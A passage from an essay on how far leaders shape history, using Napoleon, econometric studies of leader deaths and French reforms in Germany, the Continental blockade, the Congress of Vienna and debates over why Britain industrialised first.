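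But the Directory had kept abolition in law for four years, and Napoleon had an alternative in Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who governed Saint-Domingue in France's name and had partly revived its exports. Napoleon sent an army to remove him. Yellow fever and local resistance destroyed the army, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. On St Helena, Napoleon said he should have governed through Toussaint.

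Of Napoleon's choices, the invasion of Russia is the one that another ruler in his place would have been least likely to make. It grew out of a problem that any French ruler at war with Britain would have faced. Napoleon could not invade Britain, so he tried to ruin its trade by closing the ports of Europe. A ruler with a smaller empire could not have attempted a blockade on that scale. The Russian emperor, Alexander I, stopped cooperating at the end of 1810, partly because the blockade was hurting Russia's own trade. Armand de Caulaincourt, who had just served as ambassador to Russia, warned Napoleon in 1811 that Alexander would retreat and let the climate wear the French down. Napoleon invaded the next year with about half a million men and lost most of them.

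Of the three choices, the Concordat came closest to achieving what Napoleon wanted, and it also met a more widespread need in France than the other two. The invasion depended most on Napoleon himself, but he foresaw its consequences least well, and it did more than anything else to end his rule.

### What happens when leaders die

Tolstoy thought that no method could settle how much leaders matter. Nobody can rerun 1799 with Moreau in Napoleon's place, so Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, studied leaders who died in office from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after they leave may not be due to their departure. These deaths can happen at more or less any time, whatever the state of the economy.

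The two economists collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. They could measure the effect on growth for 57 who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of death. In Mozambique, for example, income per person shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year afterwards.

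Growth also fluctuates for other reasons, so they tested whether it changed more than usual around deaths. In a simplified version of their calculation, annual growth in these countries has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 6 percentage points. If leaders made no difference, the change from one five-year average to the next would have a variance of 2 × 6²/5, or 14.4. Around deaths the variance was 31 per cent higher, an excess of about 4.5. Two leaders contribute to each change, so each accounts for half the excess, or about 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would make a country about 16 per cent richer after a decade.

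| Leaders who died | Number | Variance of growth changes, compared with normal | Effect of a leader one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 31% higher | 1.5 points a year |
| Autocrats | 29 | 62% higher | 2.1 points a year |
| Democrats | 22 | The same | None detected |

(Six of the 57 are in neither group.)

For all leaders together, the evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, chance would produce an excess at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. In a second test, which makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves, the figure is about 2 per cent. When Jones and Olken repeated the tests as if each leader had died five years earlier, they found nothing unusual, as expected.

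The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Napoleon moved in that direction in 1807, when he abolished the Tribunate, the chamber that debated new laws in public. But we cannot tell from the study whether another ruler would have invaded Russia. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after leaders died, but they could easily have missed one because wars are so rare.

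Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, tested these results by shuffling the order of each country's leaders at random, keeping the length of each one's rule the same. If leaders matter, growth should match the real periods of rule better than the shuffled ones. It did, and more so in autocracies than in democracies. They report that William Easterly and Steven Pennings dispute this contrast, having found that leaders' contributions vary at least as much in democracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, also found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. We can therefore be fairly confident that leaders matter as a group without being able to tell which of them were good for growth.

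The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, because some successors did better and others worse. The tests measure how much leaders differ, so they count unintended harm to the economy, as Machel's in Mozambique presumably was, as much as deliberate improvement.

Assassination attempts provide a second experiment. On Christmas Eve 1800, royalists exploded a bomb in a Paris street moments after Napoleon's carriage passed. It killed several bystanders, but Napoleon was unhurt. If his coachman had driven slightly slower, France might have had another ruler before the Concordat, the law on slavery and the invasion of Russia.

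Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss*, studied such near misses using data on 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed their target. Countries where people try to kill the leader differ from calmer ones, so Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones, assuming that luck largely decides which succeed. A move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. They found no comparable effect for democratic leaders. Successful attempts also tended to intensify small conflicts already under way.

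Part of the difference may come from the failed assassination attempts, because a ruler who survives one can use it to justify repression. Napoleon blamed the Jacobins for the bomb of 1800 and deported about 130 of them, even though his police soon traced the bomb to royalists.

The autocrats who died had not been trying to bring about democracy, so this is further evidence that leaders matter, but not that they get what they intend. Their killers don't necessarily get what they want either. In 1881 Russian revolutionaries assassinated Alexander II on the day he approved a plan to let elected representatives advise on new laws. His son abandoned the plan and gave the police more power.

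## Which effects of Napoleon's rule lasted

One of Napoleon's companions on St Helena reported him saying there that Waterloo would wipe out the memory of his forty victories, but that nothing would wipe out his Civil Code. He was right about the Code, which France still uses, heavily amended. He had spent far more effort on his empire and on a trade blockade of Britain, and both were gone by the time he reached the island.

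### The Civil Code

The Napoleonic Code replaced a mixture of Roman law in the south of France and several hundred local customs in the north. The revolutionaries had also wanted a single code, but none of their three drafts between 1793 and 1796 was adopted. In 1800 Napoleon appointed four lawyers to draft a new one. He chaired about half of the meetings at which his Council of State debated their work, and when the Tribunate criticised it, he removed the Tribunate's most hostile members. The Code came into force in March 1804.

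The Napoleonic Code made men equal before the law, protected property (including former Church land), divided most of an inheritance equally among the children and made marriage a civil contract. It also required wives to obey their husbands. If a worker and an employer disagreed about pay, the court had to take the employer's word.

The Code is probably the best example of Napoleon steering an outcome. He had the means to impose it and intended it to last, and the kings who followed him kept it. It is less clear that the outcome could have been different, because earlier drafts suggest that France would have got some kind of code without him. He had more influence over when it came and what was in it. For instance, he argued for allowing divorce by mutual consent and for giving husbands more authority. The restored monarchy abolished divorce in 1816, and divorce did not return until 1884.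 A wife's legal duty to obey her husband lasted until 1938.

Outside France, Napoleon had another purpose for the Code. In 1806 he advised his brother Joseph, whom he had just made King of Naples, to introduce it because its equal inheritance rules would break up the great local fortunes within a few years. Only families that Joseph chose to protect would stay rich, and they would depend on him. In 1807 he told another brother, Jérôme, the new King of Westphalia in northern Germany, that people who had lived under a wise and liberal government would not want to go back to Prussian rule.

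He therefore expected the Code to keep his family on their thrones, but it outlasted their rule. Jérôme lost his throne in 1813, and the Bourbons returned to Naples in 1815. The Bourbons kept most of the Code, and Belgium and Luxembourg kept it too. Legislators in places that Napoleon never conquered, such as Chile, later borrowed from it.

### French reforms in Germany

Between 1795 and 1798, the French revolutionary government also abolished the guilds and many feudal obligations in the Rhineland, in western Germany. Guilds had controlled who could work in most urban trades, and in Cologne and Aachen they had delayed the arrival of spinning and weaving machines. Feudal obligations were payments or services that many peasants still owed to a lord. Napoleon introduced similar reforms in the states he created further east.

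*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) tests whether these reforms made Germany richer, treating the French occupation as a natural experiment. The French took territory to protect their border and spread the Revolution, and had no particular interest in places that were likely to industrialise, so if the places they took later grew faster, the reforms might be the reason.

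The researchers divided Germany into 19 territories, eight of which France had controlled for between three and 19 years. They had no reliable figures for income, so they used the share of people who lived in towns of more than 5,000. West of the river Elbe, where all the occupied territories lay, the averages were:

| Year | Occupied territories | Unoccupied territories | Gap (percentage points) |
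|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

The gap in urban share between the occupied and unoccupied territories more than doubled from 1800 to 1900. But it was already over three percentage points in 1800, before French administration had reached most of the occupied territories. After 1800, the urban share grew proportionally faster in the unoccupied territories, by a factor of 4.2 compared with 3.7 in the occupied ones.

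The study's main estimate is based on how long each occupation lasted and allows for lasting differences between territories. By 1900, each year of French rule was associated with an urban population share 0.63 percentage points higher, or 12 points higher for the 19 years that France held the Rhineland. The study found no sign of a benefit in 1850. Acemoglu and Cantoni suggest that the reforms made it easier to start new businesses, which mattered most when modern industry spread across the Continent in the second half of the century.

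Reforms also took place in states that the French never occupied. Prussia, for example, formally abolished serfdom in 1807, a year after a crushing defeat by Napoleon, and opened its trades to everyone in 1810. The researchers therefore built an index that averages the number of years four reforms had been in force: a civil code, the end of serfdom, land reform and the end of the guilds. In Brunswick, the old ruling family came back and reversed most of the changes for a time. By 1850 the four reforms had been in force there for 6, 26, 25 and 7 years respectively, which gave it a score of 16.

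A state might reform because it was already growing, which would make reform look more useful than it was. The researchers therefore used only the differences in reform that the length of French rule could predict. With this method, ten more years of reform was associated with an urban population share about three percentage points higher by 1900 or earlier. They found no evidence that the reforms did harm, but the benefits were statistically significant in only some of their tests.

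Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that the index is wrong. They changed 31 of its 57 dates and left out serfdom, which had practically disappeared in much of western Germany before the French arrived. The average scores for 1850 then became much more alike:

| Territories | Original index | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 32.4 | 32.8 |
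| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

Much of the change comes from what counts as a civil code. In the original index, Württemberg, in the south-west, has no such code until 1900, when a single code came into force across Germany. Kopsidis and Bromley use 1819, when Württemberg got a constitution that established the rule of law. They also treat Prussia's reforms of 1807 as equivalent to a code. This seems too generous to Prussia, where landlords went on judging disputes among their former serfs for decades. The true difference between occupied and unoccupied territories probably lay between the two versions.

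Kopsidis and Bromley also doubt that an occupation of three to six years could have changed how people behaved half a century later. Only the Rhineland and the Palatinate were under French control for longer. They say that these two regions had just 5 per cent of the German population, but their own figures imply about 14 per cent. Even so, most Germans had little or no experience of French government.

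Their own explanation for German industrialisation is coal. In the 1830s, with English technical help, miners in the Ruhr began to reach deep seams of coal suitable for making steel. Railways and steelworks then needed enormous amounts of it. Three territories had become major coal producers by 1900, and the French had occupied two of them. Acemoglu and Cantoni had got a similar result when they left out one of these, the County of Mark in the Ruhr, but their data still included the Rhineland's mines.

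Coal was important, but Kopsidis and Bromley's statistical model is not a good test of how important. It explains the growth of towns partly by the falling share of people who worked on farms. People who leave farming often move to a town, so this is close to explaining a change by itself.

Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, found a more basic problem. With only 13 territories west of the Elbe, the usual formulas make estimates look more precise than they are. He recalculated the margin of error with a method that works better for small samples, and found that the effect by 1900 of each year of French rule could be anywhere from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 2.2. For the Rhineland's 19 years, the range runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 41. These ranges are too wide to tell whether the reforms helped, did harm or made little difference.

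Edwards then used records from 447 Prussian counties, including teachers' pay, labourers' wages and tax receipts, to test a claim by the economists Giampaolo Lecce and Laura Ogliari that French reforms worked in places culturally similar to France. Western counties were richer than eastern ones in the late nineteenth century, and most of those that the French had ruled were in the west. But the west was already ahead before the French came. In 1784, for example, the merchant Johann Brügelmann opened a mechanised spinning mill in Ratingen, near Düsseldorf. Once Edwards allowed for such regional differences, he found no benefit from French rule and some signs of harm.

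The history of Brügelmann's mill also partly supports Acemoglu and Cantoni's view that guilds could keep machines out. He first tried to build it in the nearby Wupper valley, but a powerful merchants' association and the weavers' guild stopped him. However, an entrepreneur in the Rhineland could often move a few miles to a place with a different ruler.

The claim that French rule had a lasting effect on law survives the criticism. When the Rhineland passed to Prussia in 1815, local businessmen and lawyers who had done well under the French fought to keep the Civil Code, and it stayed in force until 1900. Edwards accepts that the Code and the early end of the guilds may have helped the economy there. In Hanover and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and undid most of the reforms. This suggests that the French could make lasting changes to a region's law if they stayed long enough to create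 a group of people who would lose from its repeal. They had the means to change the law, and the effect lasted, at least in the Rhineland. But they were trying to weaken the nobility and the Church. If their reforms also helped German industry after 1850, this was not steering, because hardly anyone in 1800 could have foreseen that industry.

Napoleon was also a less consistent reformer than his letter to Jérôme implies. According to Kopsidis and Bromley, by 1810 he was satisfied if his German allies sent troops on time, and when they asked about introducing the Code more widely, he replied that it did not suit Germany. He needed the support of nobles, including some he had created, who lived partly on peasants' dues, so he let landlords in his German states treat those dues as ordinary private property. In much of the south-west, peasants kept paying them until the revolution of 1848.

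Napoleon's largest effect on German law may have been in Prussia, which he was trying to keep weak. Prussian officials had discussed ending serfdom since the late eighteenth century, but it took their defeat by Napoleon in 1806 to get them started. Dafoe's account of competition would predict this. Napoleon did not intend the reforms, and in 1813 a reformed Prussia joined the coalition that drove him out of Germany.

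### The blockade and French cotton

Napoleon began the Continental blockade with a decree he issued in Berlin in November 1806. He hoped that closing Europe's ports to British goods would make Britain lose its best customers, run short of gold and have to make peace.

The blockade failed to defeat Britain because Napoleon lacked the means to enforce it along thousands of miles of coast. Smugglers worked from British-held islands such as Heligoland and Malta, and customs officers took bribes. Napoleon's brother Louis, the King of Holland, enforced the blockade so laxly that Napoleon annexed his kingdom in 1810. Napoleon himself sold licences to trade with the enemy because he needed the money. British exports fell sharply in 1808 and again in 1811, but merchants found new buyers in Latin America, and the British government kept fighting. Trying to close the remaining gaps helped draw Napoleon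 into Portugal, Spain and finally Russia.

It had a very different effect on French cotton mills. Britain was far ahead in mechanised spinning, and its yarn was cheap enough to keep most French competitors out. Economists call an industry like France's an infant industry. If people improve with practice, a period of protection might let such an industry catch up.

Suppose a new French mill can make a pound of yarn for 13 francs, while British yarn costs 10 francs in the same town. If experience lowers the French cost by half a franc a year, the mill can match the British price after six years. Few investors would cover its losses for that long, but if the blockade keeps British yarn out, the mill can charge enough to survive. The blockade lasted about seven years, which would have been just long enough. If British costs also fell by 0.2 francs a year, the mill would have needed ten years,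 longer than the blockade lasted.

It is hard to tell whether protection works, because governments may choose to protect industries that would have succeeded anyway. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, pseudoerasmus (2016) points out that the blockade largely avoids this problem, since Napoleon did not mean it as a commercial policy and it worked better in some parts of his empire than in others. Napoleon did hope that French manufacturers would take over Britain's customers, but he did not intend British yarn to reach some French towns more easily than others, and the comparison relies on that difference.

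Réka Juhász used Napoleon's blockade of British trade in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018). Before the blockade, British goods had a short journey to northern France. Her 2015 draft explains that the blockade moved trade to longer, more expensive routes, which raised costs more in the north than in the south. Northern spinners therefore got much more protection from British yarn, although all of France was under the same decree. To measure this, Juhász drew on hundreds of handwritten archival documents and thousands of shipping bulletins, as described in *What the Napoleonic wars teach us about protectionism* (2015).

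She found that mechanised cotton spinning grew more in the regions where protection increased most. The effect lasted long after the war. According to an early version of her abstract, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, firms in regions with more spinning capacity after the war were more productive 30 years later, and French exports of cotton goods rose substantially once trade reopened. This suggests that the mills could survive without the blockade.

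Regions where the blockade increased spinning had higher industrial output per person, after subtracting the cost of materials, until the second half of the nineteenth century. Juhász found no such advantage after that, presumably because other regions had caught up or moved into newer industries. Seven years of uneven protection, caused by shifts in smuggling routes, therefore affected where French people made things for about half a century. The Civil Code has lasted much longer.

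Juhász's evidence that the blockade changed France's position among other countries is less convincing. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2014) reports that in 1850 France and Belgium had larger cotton-spinning industries than Continental countries that had been open to British trade during the wars. She infers that adopting the new machines was far from inevitable. But the restored French monarchy went on banning most foreign cotton yarn for decades, so the French spinners of 1850 had been protected for much more than seven years. Her comparison between French regions does not have this problem, because the later ban covered the whole country.

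The blockade also did a lot of damage. Cotton does not grow in northern France, and in 1810 Napoleon put heavy duties on the raw cotton that his own spinners needed. Bordeaux and the other Atlantic ports lost much of their trade, mostly because of the British navy. In American Economic Association (2017), Juhász warns against using her results to defend tariffs today. Firms can now move technology and people between countries much more easily, and the argument only works for countries that are behind the leaders.

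The spinning industry could have developed differently, but Napoleon's policy changed it, and the change lasted for decades. He expected French manufacturers to benefit, so he had some of the foresight that steering requires, but he did not know which regions would gain, because that depended on the smugglers. Cotton was therefore a partial success, though it was a minor aim of the policy, which failed in its main aim.

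### Sugar beet and flax

Napoleon supported two other industries more deliberately. The first was beet sugar. The war at sea had cut France off from Caribbean sugar cane. A Prussian chemist, Andreas Marggraf, had shown in 1747 that beets contain the same sugar, and his former student Franz Karl Achard opened a factory in Silesia in 1801 with money from the Prussian king. In March 1811 Napoleon ordered French farmers to plant 32,000 hectares of beet and set aside a million francs. In January 1812 he visited a factory near Paris where Benjamin Delessert had produced good white sugar, and awarded him the cross of the Legion of Honour.

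When peace brought back cheap cane sugar, nearly all the new factories closed. A few people kept using the technique, and the industry recovered in the 1820s, protected by a high tariff on foreign sugar. By the late 1830s France had more than 500 beet-sugar factories, and in the 1890s beet supplied over half of the world's sugar. France is still one of the largest producers.

This was close to what Napoleon wanted, and it has lasted for two centuries. He also knew roughly what he was doing, because Achard had already shown that the process worked. But little of what his support achieved would have survived without the later tariff. The Prussian factory suggests that Europeans would have made sugar from beet whatever he did, so he mainly affected how soon France started.

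Mechanising flax spinning was a more ambitious project. Flax grew in northern France and Belgium, so linen could replace cotton, which came by sea. Inventors had mechanised cotton spinning decades earlier, but a natural gum holds flax fibres together, and machines could spin them only into coarse thread. In May 1810 Napoleon offered a million francs to anyone from any country who could invent a good flax-spinning machine. In terms of the theory of directed technical change, he was creating a large market for one invention.

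Philippe de Girard, an inventor from Provence, patented a solution that July. He soaked the flax in hot water, which softened the gum so that rollers could draw the fibres out into fine thread. But he never received the prize, because the government added demanding conditions and then Napoleon fell. Girard had borrowed heavily to build mills in Paris, and his creditors ruined him.

Girard's machine did better abroad. Two associates took the designs to England, where another man patented them in 1814. In 1815 Girard moved to Austria and set up a flax mill for its government. He later worked in Russian-ruled Poland, where the textile town of Żyrardów is named after him. In 1825 James Kay, a Lancashire spinner, patented his own version of wet spinning, and people still argue about how much of it came from Girard. Mills in Leeds and Belfast adopted the method over the next few years and soon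 dominated the trade. In the 1830s, French manufacturers who wanted modern flax machinery had to smuggle it out of Britain, which banned its export.

Napoleon correctly foresaw that the flax-spinning machine would be valuable, and he had the means to get it invented. The machine had a lasting effect on how people spin flax. But he wanted France to lead the industry and Britain to suffer, and the opposite happened. Promising a prize, as Napoleon did, can hasten an invention without giving the sponsor any control over who uses it.

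### What the victors of 1815 tried to stop

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, the powers that defeated Napoleon, negotiated a settlement for Europe at the Congress of Vienna between September 1814 and June 1815. France also took part. The four victors feared both another French conquest and another revolution, and thought that either could lead to the other.

The powers that defeated Napoleon strengthened the states along France's borders to guard against conquest. They joined Belgium to the Netherlands, gave Genoa to the kingdom of Piedmont and gave Prussia most of the Rhineland. They also agreed to meet regularly to settle disputes before they led to war. France got fairly mild terms, and by 1818 it was attending these meetings as a member.

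The powers at the Congress of Vienna restored many of the old ruling families to guard against revolution, but they did not restore the old order as a whole. Napoleon had reduced the hundreds of small German states to fewer than 40, and the Congress left most of his mergers in place because the surviving rulers did not intend to give up their gains. In France, Louis XVIII issued a charter that kept the Civil Code and an elected chamber and let the new owners of Church land keep it, because undoing the Revolution completely would have made too many enemies.

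The Austrian minister Klemens von Metternich led the effort to prevent further political change. In 1819, after a student murdered a conservative playwright, he persuaded the German states to adopt the Carlsbad Decrees. The decrees imposed censorship on newspapers and any publication shorter than 320 pages, banned nationalist student societies and put an official in every university to watch the professors. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they could use force against revolutions in other countries. Austrian troops put down uprisings in Naples and Piedmont the next year, and in 1823 a French army restored the Spanish king's absolute power.

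The system was weakest where the powers disagreed. Britain objected to a general right of intervention, and nobody could win back Spain's American colonies. When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire, Metternich saw them as more revolutionaries, but Britain, France and Russia sent fleets that helped them win independence.

In July 1830 Charles X of France tried to censor the press, dissolve a newly elected chamber and take the vote away from much of the middle class. Parisians built barricades, and within three days he had lost the city. His cousin Louis-Philippe took the throne with a more liberal charter. The Belgians rose against the Dutch king in August, and the great powers decided to recognise an independent Belgium rather than fight over it. But Russia crushed a revolt in Poland, and Austria did the same in central Italy.

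The revolutions of 1848 followed two years of bad harvests and a business slump. In February another uprising in Paris made France a republic, which gave the vote to all adult men and abolished slavery in the colonies, this time permanently. In March crowds in Vienna forced Metternich to resign, and he fled to London. The King of Prussia promised a constitution, Hungary demanded its own government, and an elected assembly met in Frankfurt to unite Germany.

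By the end of 1849 the kings had regained power almost everywhere, and Russia had sent a large army to help Austria defeat the Hungarians. But the kings did not reverse every change. Austrian peasants never again owed unpaid labour to their lords, the peasants of south-western Germany no longer owed the dues that Napoleon had let their landlords keep, and Prussia and Piedmont kept constitutions with elected chambers.

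The victors were much better at preventing conquest than revolution. No two great powers fought each other in Europe until the Crimean War, nearly forty years later. The leaders at Vienna wanted this peace and deliberately arranged it, and most of them had died by the time it ended. Other causes also helped, including exhaustion after more than twenty years of war, but there is a good case that this part of the settlement meets all four conditions.

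The victors had the means to suppress revolution for three decades, and they correctly predicted that trouble would start in Paris and spread. If their armies had not intervened, Naples, Piedmont and Spain would probably have kept constitutional governments in the 1820s. But censorship and police supervision lasted only as long as governments could enforce them, and did nothing about the grievances behind the risings. The victors delayed change in many places but did not determine what would eventually replace the old order.

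The powers at the Congress of Vienna were worst at foreseeing what would happen to Prussia. Prussia had wanted all of neighbouring Saxony, and accepted the Rhineland as part of its compensation. The other powers thought Prussia would be a useful guard against France there. Nobody at Vienna knew how valuable the region's coal would become. With the Rhineland and the rest of the Ruhr, Prussia grew into the leading industrial power on the Continent. It defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, then created a German Empire that upset the balance of power the Congress had established.

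The victors also failed to keep the Bonapartes from power. In November 1815 the four allies confirmed that no Bonaparte could ever again rule France. In December 1848 French voters elected Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon president by a huge majority. He made himself emperor four years later, and all four powers recognised him.

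## Whether the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen and could be foreseen

The diplomats at Vienna gave Prussia a coalfield without knowing what it would be worth, although Britain had been industrialising for half a century. Economists trying to explain growth also missed most of what was coming. Whether they could have done better depends partly on how likely the Industrial Revolution was.

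People often treat three questions as one: whether sustained industrial growth was bound to begin somewhere, whether it was bound to begin in the eighteenth century, and whether it was bound to begin in Britain. The answer to the first might be yes even if the answer to the other two is no. Growth itself was not new. The sociologist Jack Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, describes earlier spurts in medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China, when population, living standards and technology all rose together. Those spurts faded, whereas growth in Britain continued.

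### Coal, wages and knowledge

The best-known explanation for Britain's lead is that its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap. Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, argues that the steam engine, the spinning jenny and the coke-fired blast furnace all used more coal or capital to save labour, so they were profitable in Britain but not elsewhere. A chart in CORE Econ's *Application*, based on his data, shows that in the early 1700s building labourers' wages were higher relative to the price of energy in England than in Amsterdam, Paris, Strasbourg or Beijing.

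An invented example shows how wages affect whether a machine is worth buying. A jenny costs 100 shillings, needs 5 shillings of repairs a year, lasts ten years and saves 50 days of work a year. Where a day's work costs one shilling, the owner gains 45 shillings a year and recovers the cost in a little over two years. Where it costs 0.3 shillings, the owner gains 10 shillings a year and only recovers the cost as the machine wears out, so nobody would develop a machine for that market. Allen did the real calculation in *The Industrial Revolution in miniature* and found that the jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France or India.

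*The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* disputes his result. Such calculations depend heavily on how much the owner uses the machine. If the low-wage owner above used it enough to save 100 days a year, he would gain 25 shillings a year and the machine would pay for itself in four years.

Allen's evidence on wages is also in doubt. Judy Stephenson found that London building contractors kept part of what clients paid for each man's labour, so the men earned less than Allen's sources suggest. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, the people the jenny replaced, were poorly paid. Employers who pay high wages may also get more work in return. Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who toured France in the late 1780s, thought labour was cheapest where it looked most expensive. In *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*,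 Pseudoerasmus (2016) admires Allen's work but remains sceptical of the theory.

Coal seems the stronger half of Allen's explanation, because early steam engines burned so much of it. But Liège also had cheap coal, and it had a Newcomen engine by the early 1720s. Cheap coal therefore narrows the likely birthplaces of steam power to a few regions, but not to one.

Kenneth Pomeranz also stresses coal, but compares Britain with China. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argues that the Yangzi delta was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century and that both were running short of land. Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its workshops and could import crops from the Americas. He estimates that replacing Britain's American cotton with home-grown wool in 1830 would have taken 23 million acres, more than all the country's farmland.

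Colonies do not explain why Britain moved ahead of France, which owned Saint-Domingue, the richest sugar colony in the world. Britain also did not have to rule the land it depended on, since by 1830 most of its cotton came from the independent United States. Later income estimates also suggest that the Yangzi delta had fallen behind well before 1800.

Joel Mokyr puts more weight on what people knew and how they shared it. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he describes scholars who wrote to one another across Europe's borders and could move to a rival state if their own ruler tried to silence them. He thinks earlier bursts of invention died out because people knew that a technique worked but not why, and so ran out of ways to improve it. This explains well why growth lasted, and it suggests that some part of Europe would have industrialised within a century or two. It explains less well why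 Britain came first, because French scholars had the same knowledge. Mokyr answers that Britain had more mechanics who could turn an idea into a working machine. The jenny fits his account poorly, since James Hargreaves was a weaver with little education and his machine required no new science.

The economist Oded Galor goes back much further. In his unified growth theory, larger populations have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. Suppose 250 million people improve technology by 0.05 per cent a year, and the rate rises in proportion to population. A billion people would then improve it by 0.2 per cent a year, doubling it in about 350 years instead of 1,400. Eventually technology changes so quickly that education becomes more valuable, and parents have fewer children and school them for longer. Further progress then raises income per person instead of population.

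If Galor is right, sustained growth was bound to begin somewhere, though his model does not predict the date to within a century. British families kept having many children until the 1870s, about a hundred years after the cotton mills appeared. Galor replies that industry needed little schooling at first and more later. That is plausible, but it means other causes must explain the first decades of industrialisation, which are the ones in dispute.

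### The case for chance

Goldstone thinks that none of this made industrialisation likely, even in Europe. *The Rise of the West—or Not?* (2000) argues that a run of accidents in the late seventeenth century put England on a peculiar path. The settlement of 1689 brought compromises between Crown and Parliament and between the Anglican Church and other Protestants. The Church also took up Newton's physics, which spread to craftsmen and entrepreneurs. The flooded mines lay in or near coalfields, which let people apply what they knew about the vacuum. Some critics object that so large a change must have had a long preparation, but Goldstone calls this "linear" thinking and sees no reason why history cannot change abruptly.

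Goldstone tests his view by imagining a different November 1688. The Dutch prince William of Orange was sailing to England with an army to depose its Catholic king, James II. An east wind carried him down the Channel and kept James's navy from reaching him. In Goldstone's scenario, the wind changes and the invasion fails. James strengthens the monarchy and the Catholic Church, and England loses the freedom that encouraged experiments and new businesses. Nobody develops steam power, and the world is still agrarian today.

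The sociologist Randall Collins (2004), in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, questions each link. James had no professional civil service, so he would still have needed the mostly Protestant landed elite to govern for him. His successors would have faced the debts and divisions that weakened other absolute monarchs. Even if his successors had survived, other societies had scientists and entrepreneurs, and Collins thinks the two groups would have come together somewhere. He compares this to autumn leaves, which later storms will bring down if the first one does not.

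A counterfactual with several steps is much less likely than any one of them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a failed invasion leads to lasting royal rule, a 50 per cent chance that this prevents British industrialisation, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody else industrialises in the next two centuries. The chance of all three is 5 per cent. Goldstone would choose higher numbers, but his argument depends on every step, so Collins needs only one to fail.

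Collins is less convincing on timing. He suggests that a single event can divert history for perhaps 30 to 50 years, but he derived that range from changes in states' borders, and the timescale for inventions may be different. "Sooner or later" could also mean two centuries later. He admits that theories of economic change are not yet good enough to show whether the economy has real turning points.

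More usefully, Collins argues that changing one event leaves the other causes of change in place, which many writers forget. They assume, for example, that a Roman victory over the Germans in AD 9 would have kept the empire in Germany for good. But Rome would still have struggled to pay for armies so far from home, and would probably have lost some other battle. Writers also prefer dramatic events. Collins cites a survey of 500 books about turning points, in which 32 per cent of the cases were military and only 7 per cent were technological.

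### A race run once

Crafts thought that scholars could not explain why Britain was first. His working paper *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975), published as an article in 1977, treats invention as a search whose results depend partly on luck. Better conditions improve a country's chances of being first but do not guarantee it. To measure how much each condition mattered, a historian would need many cases to compare, but there was only one first industrial revolution. Crafts compares Britain's success to lowly Walsall's 2–0 win over Arsenal at football in the 1932–33 season. A journalist could explain how Walsall won, but nobody would conclude that it was the better team.

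He also reproduces figures that the economist W. W. Rostow collected, which show how similar the two countries were shortly before British industry pulled ahead:

| 1780 | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| Urban population (millions) | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Iron output (thousand tons) | 135 | 60 |
| Cotton used (million pounds) | 11 | 7.4 |
| Growth in income per head since 1700 | 27% | 29% |

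Britain used nearly twice as much cotton per person, but France had the larger industry and the larger market. France also granted more patents in the first half of the century, and French inventors came close to inventing the spinning jenny before Hargreaves at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s.

Crafts wants to separate "why the eighteenth century?" from "why England?", because an invention can be almost certain to arrive in a given century even when it is unclear which country will make it first. Suppose France has a 3 per cent chance each year of making the decisive inventions in cotton and Britain has a 2 per cent chance. Britain still gets there first about 40 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds within a century is over 99 per cent. The winner's advantage may then grow, because one decisive invention makes others more likely, so Britain's clear lead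 in 1790 does not show that it was the more likely winner in 1740.

He goes slightly too far when he says that the result reveals nothing about the odds beforehand, because it is weak evidence about them. If someone thinks it equally likely that the odds were 60 to 40 in Britain's favour or 60 to 40 in France's, a British win should raise their confidence that Britain was the favourite from 50 to 60 per cent.

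The historian David Landes made a stronger objection in 1994, that Britain was ahead in several industries. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in Shropshire in 1709, and Newcomen built his engine soon afterwards, so neither followed from the success of cotton. If the two countries had been evenly matched and the three breakthroughs independent, the chance of Britain making all three would have been one in eight. But two of the three were not fully independent, because both depended on coal. That shared cause is a reason to think Britain really was the favourite in iron and steam, though Crafts's doubts remain reasonable for cotton.

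### How hindsight distorts the odds

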